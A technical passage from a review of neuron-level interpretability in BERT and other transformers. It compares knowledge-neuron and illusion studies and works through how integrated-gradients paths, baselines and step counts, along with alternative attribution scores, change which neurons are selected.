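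The dataset explanation could also count against the knowledge neurons. PARAREL is itself a narrow collection of short sentences, and given the illusion, we would expect units to seem to have a clear meaning within one such collection. Dai and colleagues also tested their neurons on web texts, but they collected those texts separately for each fact. They did not search large, unrelated corpora for whatever activates a knowledge neuron most, which is the test that coordinate 221 failed.

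For attribution, Dai and colleagues start from a fact and rank neurons, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues start from a coordinate and rank sentences. The two methods can give different results for the same unit, and both results can be correct. For instance, the neuron that promotes "John" can score highly for the fourth Gospel even if its most activating texts are about password cracking.

The layer explanation is the weakest. If the remark is correct and the illusion occurs in layers 2, 7 and 12, the layer number cannot explain much. Besides, most of the knowledge neurons are in the upper layers, near where the BERT study did its main work.

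The reader's list leaves out two large differences between the studies, the kind of unit and the token position. The difference in units is easy to miss because both papers use the word "neuron". *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) surveys research on feed-forward layer activations and includes both studies, even though the BERT illusion study measured the hidden state.

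| | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base-uncased | BERT-base-cased |
| Unit | Hidden-state coordinate (768 per layer) | MLP neuron (3,072 per layer) |
| Token position | Classification token | The blank |
| Layers | 12, with an informal look at 2 and 7 | All 12; most selected neurons in the upper layers |
| Choice of units | Random | Highest scores shared by several prompts |
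| Score | The coordinate's value, used to rank sentences | Integrated gradients on the right answer, used to rank neurons |
| Texts | Four general corpora | PARAREL prompts, then web texts about each fact |
| Evidence of meaning | Patterns that people noticed | Changes in the answer's probability; activation on the web texts |

The two studies differ in eight ways, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. The differences in unit and position alone could be enough. BERT computes its answer from the final hidden state at the blank, so the final hidden state at the classification token has no effect on that answer. Any method that scores effects on the answer, including integrated gradients, would therefore give a score of zero to all 768 coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

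### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better comparison would use a single model and cross the main choices:

- unit: hidden-state coordinate or MLP neuron;
- token position: classification token or blank;
- layer: 2, 7 or 12;
- selection: at random, by raw activation, or by integrated gradients on the right answer.

This gives 36 combinations. Two are unusable because integrated gradients cannot rank units at the classification token in layer 12, where all the scores are zero. For each of the other 34, one could select 20 units and collect each unit's top ten sentences from each of the four corpora and from PARAREL, masking a word in every sentence. Annotators would then look for patterns in these sets and in random sets from each collection, without knowing how each set was chosen. The random sets matter especially for PARAREL, because many of its prompts resemble each other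 anyway.

The main result would be how often a unit shows the same pattern in different collections. If randomly chosen MLP neurons do so and hidden-state coordinates do not, the choice of unit explains much of the disagreement. If only the neurons that integrated gradients selects do so, the selection explains it. The experiment would also replace the remark about layers 2 and 7 with numbers. It could not fully separate the reader's first and third explanations, since an attribution method may matter because it finds specialized neurons.

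It would be a lot of work. Twenty units in each of 34 combinations, with five collections, make 3,400 sets, not counting the random ones, compared with 87 in the original study.

### Whether MLP neurons have one main meaning

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, addressed the illusion for MLP neurons, though only in the last few layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They selected neurons whose output weights closely match one token, and argued that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently because they promote that token in any context. One neuron for "number" is active in both "peaked at number one" and "passport number". Its contribution to the output is the same in both cases, although someone who looks only at the texts might see two meanings.

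Neo and colleagues also drew their prompts from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. All 50 prompt sets they checked included texts from at least two of these datasets, and 36 included texts from four or more. This variety makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But they did not compare a neuron's top texts dataset by dataset, and they acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

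Judging a neuron by its output has since become more common. Shone and Dunlap cite the BERT illusion study as one reason researchers turned away from individual neurons. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions. But one of their example neurons adds "John", and an automatic description of when it activates did not mention "John". Some activations that seem unrelated may therefore have a common purpose that is not apparent from the texts.

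Cammarata similarly reports that preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B found one main job in roughly 90% of cases and two related jobs in about 7%, while nobody yet understands the other 2% to 4%. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred where "boat" was about to come next. The labeling tool missed this pattern because it considered only the preceding text.

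Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a related model have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that most neurons have a single or dominant function, while some have several unrelated ones.

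These findings concern a different unit from the BERT study, which makes the two easier to reconcile. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models probably store more features than dimensions in the hidden state but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the hidden state. If that is right, a hidden-state coordinate should look more like a mixture of features than an MLP neuron does. The claim is still disputed. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the opposite view, that each neuron's activation contributes to several features depending on context.

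The choice of texts can also make MLP neurons look more selective than they are. Some models run only selected groups of neurons, called experts, on each token. inneratom-ai found that these neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the model sends to them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The result may differ there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

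testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied to the Goodfire results by recalling why people study the insides of models at all: to explain and anticipate behavior in situations that the training data did not cover. For that purpose, a neuron's label has to hold on unfamiliar texts too. The direct test would be to write the label from one corpus and check it on another, as the BERT study did for hidden-state coordinates. The recent results also come from newer models such as Qwen and Llama, whose MLPs multiply two signals to get each activation, while BERT's use a single one. Cammarata's 90% is therefore not an estimate for BERT, and inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test it even for the newer models.

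## How the integration path and its starting point change the scores

The third explanation on the reader's list, that the attribution method matters, can apply even when researchers all use integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for a network's inputs, but an MLP neuron is an internal unit whose activation depends on the text and on how earlier layers processed it. To score a neuron, we have to decide whether to vary the text or the activation itself, what the other neurons should do along the path, and where the path should start.

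### Moving the text or moving the activation

Arora and colleagues blame this gap in the original paper for "a profusion of differing techniques", and describe three of them.

Conductance stays closest to the original. Sundararajan and Yan proposed it with Dhamdhere in a follow-up paper. All the input vectors move in a straight line from a reference text $x'$ to the actual text $x$, and the model recomputes every neuron at each point. The score of a neuron with activation $n$ is the part of the output's change that passes through it:

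$$\mathrm{Cond}_n(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial n}\,\frac{d\,n(x(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

Inside the integral, $\partial F/\partial n$ measures how strongly the output responds to the neuron at that point on the path, and $dn/d\alpha$ measures how fast the neuron's activation is changing there. A point therefore contributes to the neuron's score only if the activation is changing and the output responds to it. In practice, a sum over $m$ steps approximates the integral, multiplying each gradient by the change in activation since the previous step.

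IG-inputs uses the same path but a simpler sum. It averages the gradient over all the steps and multiplies the average by the neuron's total change:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_n(x) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial n}$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the point $k/m$ of the way along the line. Arora and colleagues consider this a mistake in setting up the integral, but a reasonable approximation to conductance if the neuron changes at a fairly steady rate.

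IG-activations leaves the text alone. It reads off the neuron's activation on both texts, then keeps the actual text and overwrites the activation with values between the two:

$$\mathrm{IGact}_n(x) = \big(n(x) - n(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x;\, n = n^{(k)})}{\partial n}, \qquad n^{(k)} = n(x') + \tfrac{k}{m}\big(n(x) - n(x')\big)$$

As Arora and colleagues describe it, this is IG "pretending that $y$ is an input variable", where $y$ is their symbol for the neuron. (The appendix where they compare the methods leaves out the factor $1/m$ in both of the last two formulas. This must be a slip, since the scores would then grow with the number of steps.)

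We get Dai and colleagues' score from IG-activations by starting the activation at zero instead of $n(x')$ and taking $F$ to be the probability of the right answer.

| Version | What moves | Where the neuron starts |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The text; all neurons follow | Its activation on the reference text |
| IG-inputs | The text; all neurons follow | Its activation on the reference text |
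| IG-activations | The activation; the text stays fixed | Its activation on the reference text |
| Dai and colleagues | The activation; the text stays fixed | Zero |

These paths are easy to mix up. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that make language models prefer true answers to false ones. They describe their path as a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, as in conductance or IG-inputs, but their formula moves the neuron's activation in a straight line, as in IG-activations. The two paths usually differ because the activation of a neuron deep inside the network does not change at a steady rate when the input does.

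### One neuron or a whole layer

The formulas for IG-activations and for Dai and colleagues' score use a one-at-a-time path, on which one neuron changes while all the others keep their actual values. On a joint path, all the neurons in a layer change together and reach their actual values at the same moment.

The paper by Dai and colleagues describes a one-at-a-time path, but their released code uses a joint one. For each layer, the code makes 20 scaled copies of the vector of 3,072 activations at the blank, substitutes each copy for the original, and computes the gradients for all 3,072 neurons at once.

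The reason is probably the amount of computation required. With 20 steps, one-at-a-time paths would take 737,280 gradient computations to score BERT-base's 36,864 neurons on one prompt. Joint paths take 240, 20 for each of the 12 layers. Moving the text takes only 20, because one backward pass per step yields the gradients for every layer.

The independent replication, *knowledge neurons*, almost certainly uses joint paths too. According to its documentation, finding and testing the neurons for all PARAREL facts takes about a day on a decent graphics processor. With roughly a quarter of a million prompts, one-at-a-time paths would need about 190 billion gradient computations, far too many to finish in a day. Arora and colleagues almost certainly use joint paths as well, although their formula shows a single neuron moving. They report using 10 backward passes on a model with more than 450,000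 MLP neurons, which is possible only if many neurons move together.

### What the scores add up to

On a one-at-a-time path from zero, as equation 5 implied, IG reduces to a subtraction: the score is the effect of setting that neuron to zero. The same holds for any other starting value $r$. Let $g(t)$ be the output when the neuron has activation $t$ and all the others keep their actual values. If the neuron's actual activation is $a$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

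$$(a - r)\int_0^1 g'\big(r + \alpha(a - r)\big)\,d\alpha = g(a) - g(r)$$

The integral equals the effect of setting the neuron to $r$, so it depends only on the output at the two ends of the path, however much the output rises and falls in between. One ablation run gives the same number without any gradients.

On a joint path, the same argument applies to the layer as a whole. Let the layer have $N$ neurons with actual activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and let $h(\alpha) = F(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)$ be the output when all of them are scaled by $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

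$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)$$

Integrating the $i$-th term from 0 to 1 gives the score of neuron $i$. Integrating the left side gives $h(1) - h(0)$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Attr}_i = F(a_1, \dots, a_N) - F(0, \dots, 0)$$

In Dai and colleagues' code, the scores sum to the effect of zeroing all 3,072 neurons of one layer at the position of the blank. This is ordinary completeness, with the layer as the input and the rest of the model as the network. But completeness fixes only the total, and each neuron's share depends on the other neurons' values along the path.

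So although equation 5 implies that a neuron's score equals the effect of zeroing it, this equality does not hold for the scores that the released code computes. The paper's zeroing test is therefore somewhat less circular than the equation suggests.

Joint paths also make scores harder to compare between layers. Each layer has its own total, so scores of 0.05 in layer 3 and layer 11 are shares of two different effects. The 12 totals need not add up to the effect of zeroing all the layers together.

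In a transformer, each block adds its MLP's output to the hidden state, so part of the input's influence bypasses the MLP. The conductances of one layer's MLP neurons therefore sum only to the part of the output's change that passes through that MLP.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose the output is $F = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two neurons in the same layer. On our prompt, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, so the sum is 1.6 and the output is saturated at 1. We keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.2 times the highest score.

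Activation times gradient gives 0 for both neurons, because a small change in either leaves the output at 1. There is nothing to rank.

If we raise one neuron at a time from zero while the other keeps its actual value, each neuron's score is the full output, 1, minus the output without that neuron. Without $a$, the output would be 0.6, so $a$ scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Without $b$, the output would still be 1, so $b$ scores 0 and we keep only $a$.

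When we scale both neurons together from zero, their sum is $1.6\alpha$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha = 0.625$. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each averages 0.625 over the path. Neuron $a$ scores $1 \times 0.625 = 0.625$ and neuron $b$ scores $0.6 \times 0.625 = 0.375$, so we keep both.

Now suppose that on most texts $a$ is about 0.9 and $b$ is about 0, and that we start jointly from these typical values. The sum is $0.9 + 0.7\alpha$, which reaches 1 after one seventh of the path. Neuron $a$ rises by 0.1 over the full path and scores $0.1/7 \approx 0.014$, while $b$ rises by 0.6 and scores $0.6/7 \approx 0.086$. The cut-off is 0.017, so we keep only $b$.

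| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | No ranking |
| One at a time from zero | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | $a$ |
| Jointly from zero | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | $a$ and $b$ |
| Jointly from typical values | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.1 | $b$ |
| One at a time from typical values | 0 | 0 | 0 | No ranking |

All of these results are calculated correctly. The one-at-a-time score shows that the output does not need $b$ as long as $a$ is there. The joint score from zero divides the whole output between the two neurons, since they produce it together. Starting from typical values measures how this prompt differs from the typical case. Since $a$ is nearly always on, most of that small difference comes from $b$.

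Scores from one-at-a-time paths add up to too little when neurons can substitute for each other, as they can here, and to too much when each neuron's effect depends on the other being active. For example, if the output were $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and both activations were 1, removing either neuron would take the output from 1 to 0. Each neuron would score 1, for a total of 2, while a joint path from zero would give each 0.5.

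The versions that move from a reference text to the actual text can give still other scores, because the order in which the neurons' activations rise can matter. Suppose that both neurons start at 0 on the reference text, $a$ rises to 1 during the first half of the path, and $b$ rises to 0.6 during the second half. The output is already saturated when $b$ starts to rise, so conductance gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. If $b$ rises first, conductance gives 0.6 to $b$ and 0.4 to $a$, although the activations at both ends of the path are the same.

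IG-inputs does not generally satisfy completeness, and taking more steps would not fix this. When $a$ rises first, the gradient is 1 for half of the path, so $a$ scores 0.5 and $b$ scores 0.3. These scores add up to 0.8, although the output rose by 1. When $b$ rises first, $a$ scores 0.7 and $b$ scores 0.42, which add up to 1.12.

How closely real models resemble the example depends on how much their response curves and saturates. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed individual neurons' activations while the models answered factual prompts, and found that the output responds roughly linearly. Where that holds, the gradient is about the same everywhere on a path that changes one neuron at a time, so multiplying a single gradient by the distance gives nearly the same result as integrating.

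The choice between one-at-a-time and joint paths can still matter, because changing neurons one at a time cannot show how much they depend on each other. For example, $F = ab$ is exactly linear in each neuron when the other stays fixed. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, each neuron scores 0.6 on its own path from zero, but only 0.3 on the joint path.

### Choosing the starting point

Zero is the simplest starting point, and it is partly justified for BERT because gelu leaves an inactive neuron close to zero. But some neurons, like those that Dai and colleagues selected by raw activation, are strongly active on almost any text. Zero is an unusual value for these neurons, so a score computed from zero includes credit for activity unrelated to the fact. Neuron $a$ in the example is one of them.

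Using an average over many texts as the starting point removes this constant activity, but choosing the texts is difficult. If we average over other wordings of the same fact, the starting point already contains much of the activity we are looking for. Neurons that respond to any question about a capital will lose most of their score if we average over prompts about capitals, but will keep more of it if we average over Wikipedia.

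The integration path can also start from a neuron's activation on a counterfactual prompt. To study subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues paired prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and scored neurons on the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". A neuron with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, however strongly it affects the output, because its path has no length. This leaves neurons that respond to the number of the subject.

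For the Irish example, we could start from the activations on "The capital of France is ___". Neurons that only respond to a question about a capital would then drop off the list. If we started from "The currency of Ireland is ___" instead, those neurons could stay on the list, and neurons that only respond to Ireland would drop off. The two lists might have little in common, even though both are for the same fact. Choosing a starting point this way is useful if we know which part of the fact we want to study, but neither list is the definitive set of neurons for Dublin.

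Not every prompt has a natural counterpart. Arora and colleagues also tested a setting without pairs, where they started the integration path at zero. Their formula then matches that of Dai and colleagues, except that the output is still a difference between logits rather than a probability.

Versions that vary the input text need a complete reference input to start from. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, applied conductance to the MLP neurons of three models that score how well a passage answers a search query. They explain that the model's output for the reference input should ideally favour neither "relevant" nor "not relevant". Language has no obvious equivalent of the black image used for pictures, so they followed earlier work and replaced the text under study with the padding token, which normally fills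 the unused space after a short text.

Padding probably doesn't amount to "no information" for such a model. BERT's attention step normally ignores padding, so the model gets little training on it. The mask token is a better candidate, because BERT learned to treat it as a missing word. But a fully masked sentence is still far from BERT's training data, in which at most 15% of the tokens were masked.

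*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem during training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. It therefore learns a representation of "no information at this position", and inputs with some or all words masked resemble its training data. This makes a masked input much easier to justify as the reference. A path through the input vectors still passes through artificial points, though, because it blends mask and word vectors, and the model was trained only on whole tokens.

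### Reference activations from an artificial sentence

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, combine a reference text with a path through activations. They looked for knowledge neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models with a method from their own earlier work, Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients. For each prompt, they build a reference sentence of the same length using the token that marks the end of a text. The activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ on this sentence, $w_j'^{(l)}$, is the starting point, and $\bar w_j^{(l)}$ is the activation on the actual prompt. The score is

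$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_j^{(l)}) = \Delta w_j^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w_j'^{(l)} + \alpha\,\Delta w_j^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_j^{(l)}}\,d\alpha, \qquad \Delta w_j^{(l)} = \bar w_j^{(l)} - w_j'^{(l)}$$

where $F$ is again the probability of the right answer. They compute such a score for each word of the prompt, add up the results, and divide by the sum over neurons.

Using a string of end markers as the baseline input lets each neuron start from its own value instead of zero. Chen and colleagues chose this method because they judged it the most precise in the literature. But such a string is also odd text, and it may not bring a neuron to its usual level of activity.

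In addition, the integral differs from the sum that Chen and colleagues give for computing it. The integral multiplies the average gradient by the change in the neuron's activation along the path, $\Delta w_j^{(l)}$, as IG requires, but the sum multiplies it by the full activation, $\bar w_j^{(l)}$. The two therefore agree only if the neuron's activation starts at zero.

The difference can reverse a ranking. In the two-neuron example, starting jointly from the typical values (0.9, 0) gave an average gradient of one seventh. Multiplying this gradient by the full activations, instead of by their change from the typical values, raises $a$'s score from 0.014 to 0.143 and leaves $b$'s at 0.086. Neuron $a$ moves from below the cut-off to first place, and the two scores sum to 0.229 although the output changed by only 0.1. If the code follows the printed sum, neurons that are always active regain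 much of the credit that the reference point was supposed to remove.

### Matching the score to the test

Researchers usually test attribution scores by ablation, which needs its own replacement value. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured the effect of using a replacement value that differs from the score's reference point. The study used flyvis, an artificial network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system, and scored 604 classes of connections between cell types rather than neurons. The network is small enough that Dhawan could replace each class separately and measure its true effect, which gives a standard for judging the scores. Obtaining the same standard in a large language model would take much more computation.

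Dhawan used ten trained versions of the network and two outputs, both measuring the direction of motion that the network assigns to a moving pattern. Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with one of three things: nothing (zero), its average signal from movies of patterns moving in other directions (average), or its signal from the movie for the other output (counterfactual).

The table compares two kinds of score. The IG score came from moving all 604 connections together in 20 steps. The other score needed less compute because it used only the gradient at the network's actual state, multiplied by the change that the replacement would make. The rank correlation covers all 604 connections for the main output, where 1 means the same order as the true effects and 0 means no relation. The other columns show how many of the 20 connections with the largest true effects were also in the score's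 top 20, averaged over both outputs.

| Score built for | True effect measured with | IG: rank correlation | IG: top 20 found | Single gradient: rank correlation | Single gradient: top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average | 0.12 | 8.8 | 0.19 | 9.7 |
| Average | Average | 0.57 | 10.1 | 0.88 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.22 | 9.1 | 0.28 | 9.6 |
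| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.64 | 9.8 | 0.81 | 11.4 |

Scores computed with zero as the reference point barely predict the overall order of effects under the other replacements. For IG, the correlation drops from 0.78 to 0.12 when the test switches from zero to the average, and rises to 0.57 when the score also uses the average as its reference point. The choice of reference point affects the top of the ranking much less. IG finds about nine or ten of the 20 most important connections whichever reference point it uses, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

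This is mildly reassuring for lists of knowledge neurons, which depend only on the highest scores. But the top 20 of 604 connections make up about 3%, while four neurons in BERT-base make up about 0.01%. A list covering such a smaller share could easily be more sensitive. Even with a matching reference point, IG missed about half of the connections it should have found.

A connection's true effect depends on the replacement. On average, only 6.6 connections for the main output and 5.3 for the other output were in the true top 20 under all three replacements. This comparison used no attribution method, so a better one would not have made the lists agree. Dhawan therefore treats the three replacements as separate causal questions.

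A single gradient outperformed IG. IG fell short because on the joint path it divides up the effect of changing all the connections together, while Dhawan measured the true effects by changing one connection at a time. The derivation for one-at-a-time paths shows that IG would have reproduced those effects almost exactly on such paths. Numerical error was probably a minor factor, since for the path based on averages, the scores missed the total they should have added up to by a median of about 0.6% of the normal output.

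The results also show that averaging over the wrong material can mislead. When Dhawan replaced connections with their average signal from the same movie, a search in 16 of 20 cases found very small sets of connections that seemed to reproduce the network's behavior. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The others worked because the averages carried information about the movie into the network. With averages from other movies, only about 16 of the true top 20 connections for the main output remained.

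Studies of language models often compute scores from one reference point and ablate neurons to another, a mismatch that Dhawan tested. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues start from activations on a reference input but test the selected neurons by setting them to zero. Arora and colleagues start from a counterfactual prompt or from zero, and in their main tests set neurons to their average over a dataset. If Dhawan's results carry over, such studies can still find many of the important neurons, but the sizes of their scores poorly predict the effects of ablation.

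### Steps and numerical error

The exact results above assume exact integrals. Dai and colleagues, Li and colleagues and the example in the *knowledge neurons* documentation approximate them with 20 steps, and Arora and colleagues use 10. Arora and colleagues describe IG as noisy in deep models and say it takes a lot of computation to estimate accurately. This is one reason they prefer RelP, which needs a single backward pass.

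Whether 20 steps are enough depends on where the output changes along the path. In the two-neuron example, the joint IG scores from zero should total 1. With 20 equally spaced points ending at the actual activations, 12 lie before saturation, so the average gradient is 0.6 instead of 0.625, and the scores total 0.96.

When the path starts from the typical values, the output changes only in the first seventh of the path, which contains only two of the 20 points. The scores therefore total 0.07 instead of 0.1, an error of 30%. With 300 steps, the total is 0.098. With five steps, every point falls where the output is constant, so both neurons score zero.

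| Steps | Total from zero (exact: 1) | Total from typical values (exact: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.098 |

The ranking stays the same in this example because both neurons have the same gradient at every point on the path, so the error scales both scores by the same factor. In a real model, neurons' gradients change differently along the path. If a neuron's gradient is large mainly in a short stretch that the steps miss, the neuron falls in the ranking.

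Such stretches are likely when the output is a probability. Gradients through the softmax nearly vanish when the right answer is either very unlikely or almost certain, because the derivative is $p(1-p)$. If the probability of "Dublin" jumps from near 0 to near 1 in a small part of the path, most of the 20 gradients contribute almost nothing.

For joint paths, completeness provides a check that takes only two runs of the model, one with the layer intact and one with the layer at its reference point. The difference between the two outputs should equal the sum of the scores. Dhawan reports the gap between them, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the same kind of check for inputs. A large gap means that more steps are needed, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there are enough, because an overestimate for one neuron can cancel an underestimate for another. It is safer to also double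 the number of steps and check whether the same neurons stay above the cut-off.

Another remedy, besides adding steps, is to place most of them where the model's output changes. Vast and colleagues did this with an existing algorithm, Integrated Decision Gradients. In the two-neuron example that starts from typical values, the algorithm would concentrate the steps in the first seventh of the path, where equal spacing put only two of the 20.

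## Scores other than integrated gradients

Christiano suspected that any reasonable attribution method would find much the same neurons. Several teams have since used scores that avoid the integral, mostly because computing it takes so many backward passes. They usually compare scores by removing the neurons each one selects and checking which removal hurts the answer most. Two methods can do equally well on this test and still select different neurons, so checking whether they agree requires counting the neurons they share.

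### Reading the answer straight off a layer

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score neurons with one forward pass and no backward pass. A neuron with activation $m$ and value vector $v$ adds $mv$ to the hidden state. Let $x$ be the hidden state at the last token just before the MLP adds its output. The neuron's score for the answer $w$ is

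$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

The two probabilities come from multiplying each vector directly by the model's output matrix, as if the layer were the last one. The score therefore doesn't measure what later layers do with the neuron's output.

Their example has a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to the others raises this to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to the others has the same effect, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Doubling the first neuron's activation makes it add 6 to the first logit and 2 to the others, which raises the probability to 0.64. So the effect of a neuron's activation depends on what its value vector promotes.

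Yu and Ananiadou compared eight methods on quiz questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. They kept only questions for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, which left 1,350 for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Each method picked ten MLP neurons per question. Yu and Ananiadou then set these neurons' weights to zero and measured the answer's probability, log-probability and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the answer's place in the model's ranking. Lower values mean the method found more important neurons.

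| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT2-large: MRR | Probability | Log-prob. | Llama-7B: MRR | Probability | Log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Log-probability from $mv$ alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
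| Activation size ÷ answer's rank in $v$ | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
| 1 ÷ answer's rank in $v$ | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Length of $v$ | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Activation size × length of $v$ | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Activation size | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

The log-probability increase ranks first in every column, although all three metrics describe the same ablation, so they are not independent tests. The three scores that ignore the answer are nearly useless. Removing the most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely. Raw activation also failed in Dai and colleagues' comparison. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge as a limitation that they did not include gradient-based or causal methods, so the table does not show how their score compares with IG.

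Taking the logarithm also changes which layers the neurons come from. In Llama-7B, with layers numbered from 0, scoring neurons by probability increase selected them only in layers 23 to 31, while scoring by log-probability increase selected them in layers 17 to 31. A neuron in a middle layer may raise the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. This tenfold increase is large in log-probability but adds only 0.0009 to the probability.

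Positive and negative scores also largely cancel out. For capitals in Llama-7B, the positive scores of all MLP neurons add up to 77.6 and the total is 5.1, so the negative scores must add up to −72.5. Yu and Ananiadou point out that the top 100 neurons' scores add up to 6.3, about the same as the total for all neurons. But these 100 account for only 8% of the positive total, and the two totals are close because most of the other neurons' scores cancel out.

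### Value neurons and query neurons

A score computed only at a neuron's own layer misses neurons that act by activating other neurons. Yu and Ananiadou therefore distinguish value neurons, which raise the answer's probability directly, from query neurons, which help activate the value neurons. To find query neurons, they take the inner product of a candidate neuron's output with a value neuron's key. A larger product means that the candidate contributes more to activating the value neuron.

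The value neurons were in deep layers, while shallow and middle MLP layers held many neurons that acted only as query neurons. The shallow query neurons had little direct effect on the answer, but zeroing 1,000 of them per question reduced its probability by an average of 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

IG does not separate the two kinds of neuron because its gradient passes through all the later layers. We should expect a list of neurons chosen by IG to contain both kinds, and so to differ from a list of value neurons even if both scores are accurate. A neuron of either kind need not store the fact. For example, the tokens that one value neuron in GPT2-large promotes most include Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and Belarus.

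*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) adapts the idea to broad concepts such as hate speech. It averages the model's last-layer hidden states over many examples and feeds the average back in as if it were a single word vector. It then zeroes each neuron and measures, directly from the output of that neuron's layer, how the scores of a set of related words change. This takes one evaluation per neuron instead of one for each neuron on each example. But the first layer never received such vectors in training, so neurons may respond to the average differently than they do to text.

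### Measured gradients and NeurGrad

Zhao and colleagues found that the output responds roughly linearly to changes in a single neuron's activation. They call the slope of the best-fitting line the neuron empirical gradient. To measure it directly, they shifted the activation in steps of 0.2 between −10 and +10, which takes 100 forward passes for each combination of neuron, prompt and answer. Covering all of BERT-base would take 3.7 million passes per prompt. They also looked for a way to estimate the slope with less computation.

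The NeurGrad estimate is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the sign of the activation (+1 or −1). It needs one forward and one backward pass. The paper that introduced NeurGrad tested it by comparing several scores with measured slopes for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, using 100 random neurons on each of 1,000 prompts.

| | Plain gradient | IG | Log-probability increase | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
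| Correlation with slope, BERT-base and BERT-large | −0.89 and −0.93 | 0.72 to 0.74 | Not tested | Above 0.99 |
| Correlation with slope, Llama2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Running time, Llama2-7B | 0.15 s | 19.3 s | 6.1 s | 0.16 s |

The log-probability increase takes much longer to compute than one forward pass, presumably because it requires a separate set of token probabilities for each of the model's 352,256 MLP neurons. The number of passes is therefore an incomplete measure of computing time.

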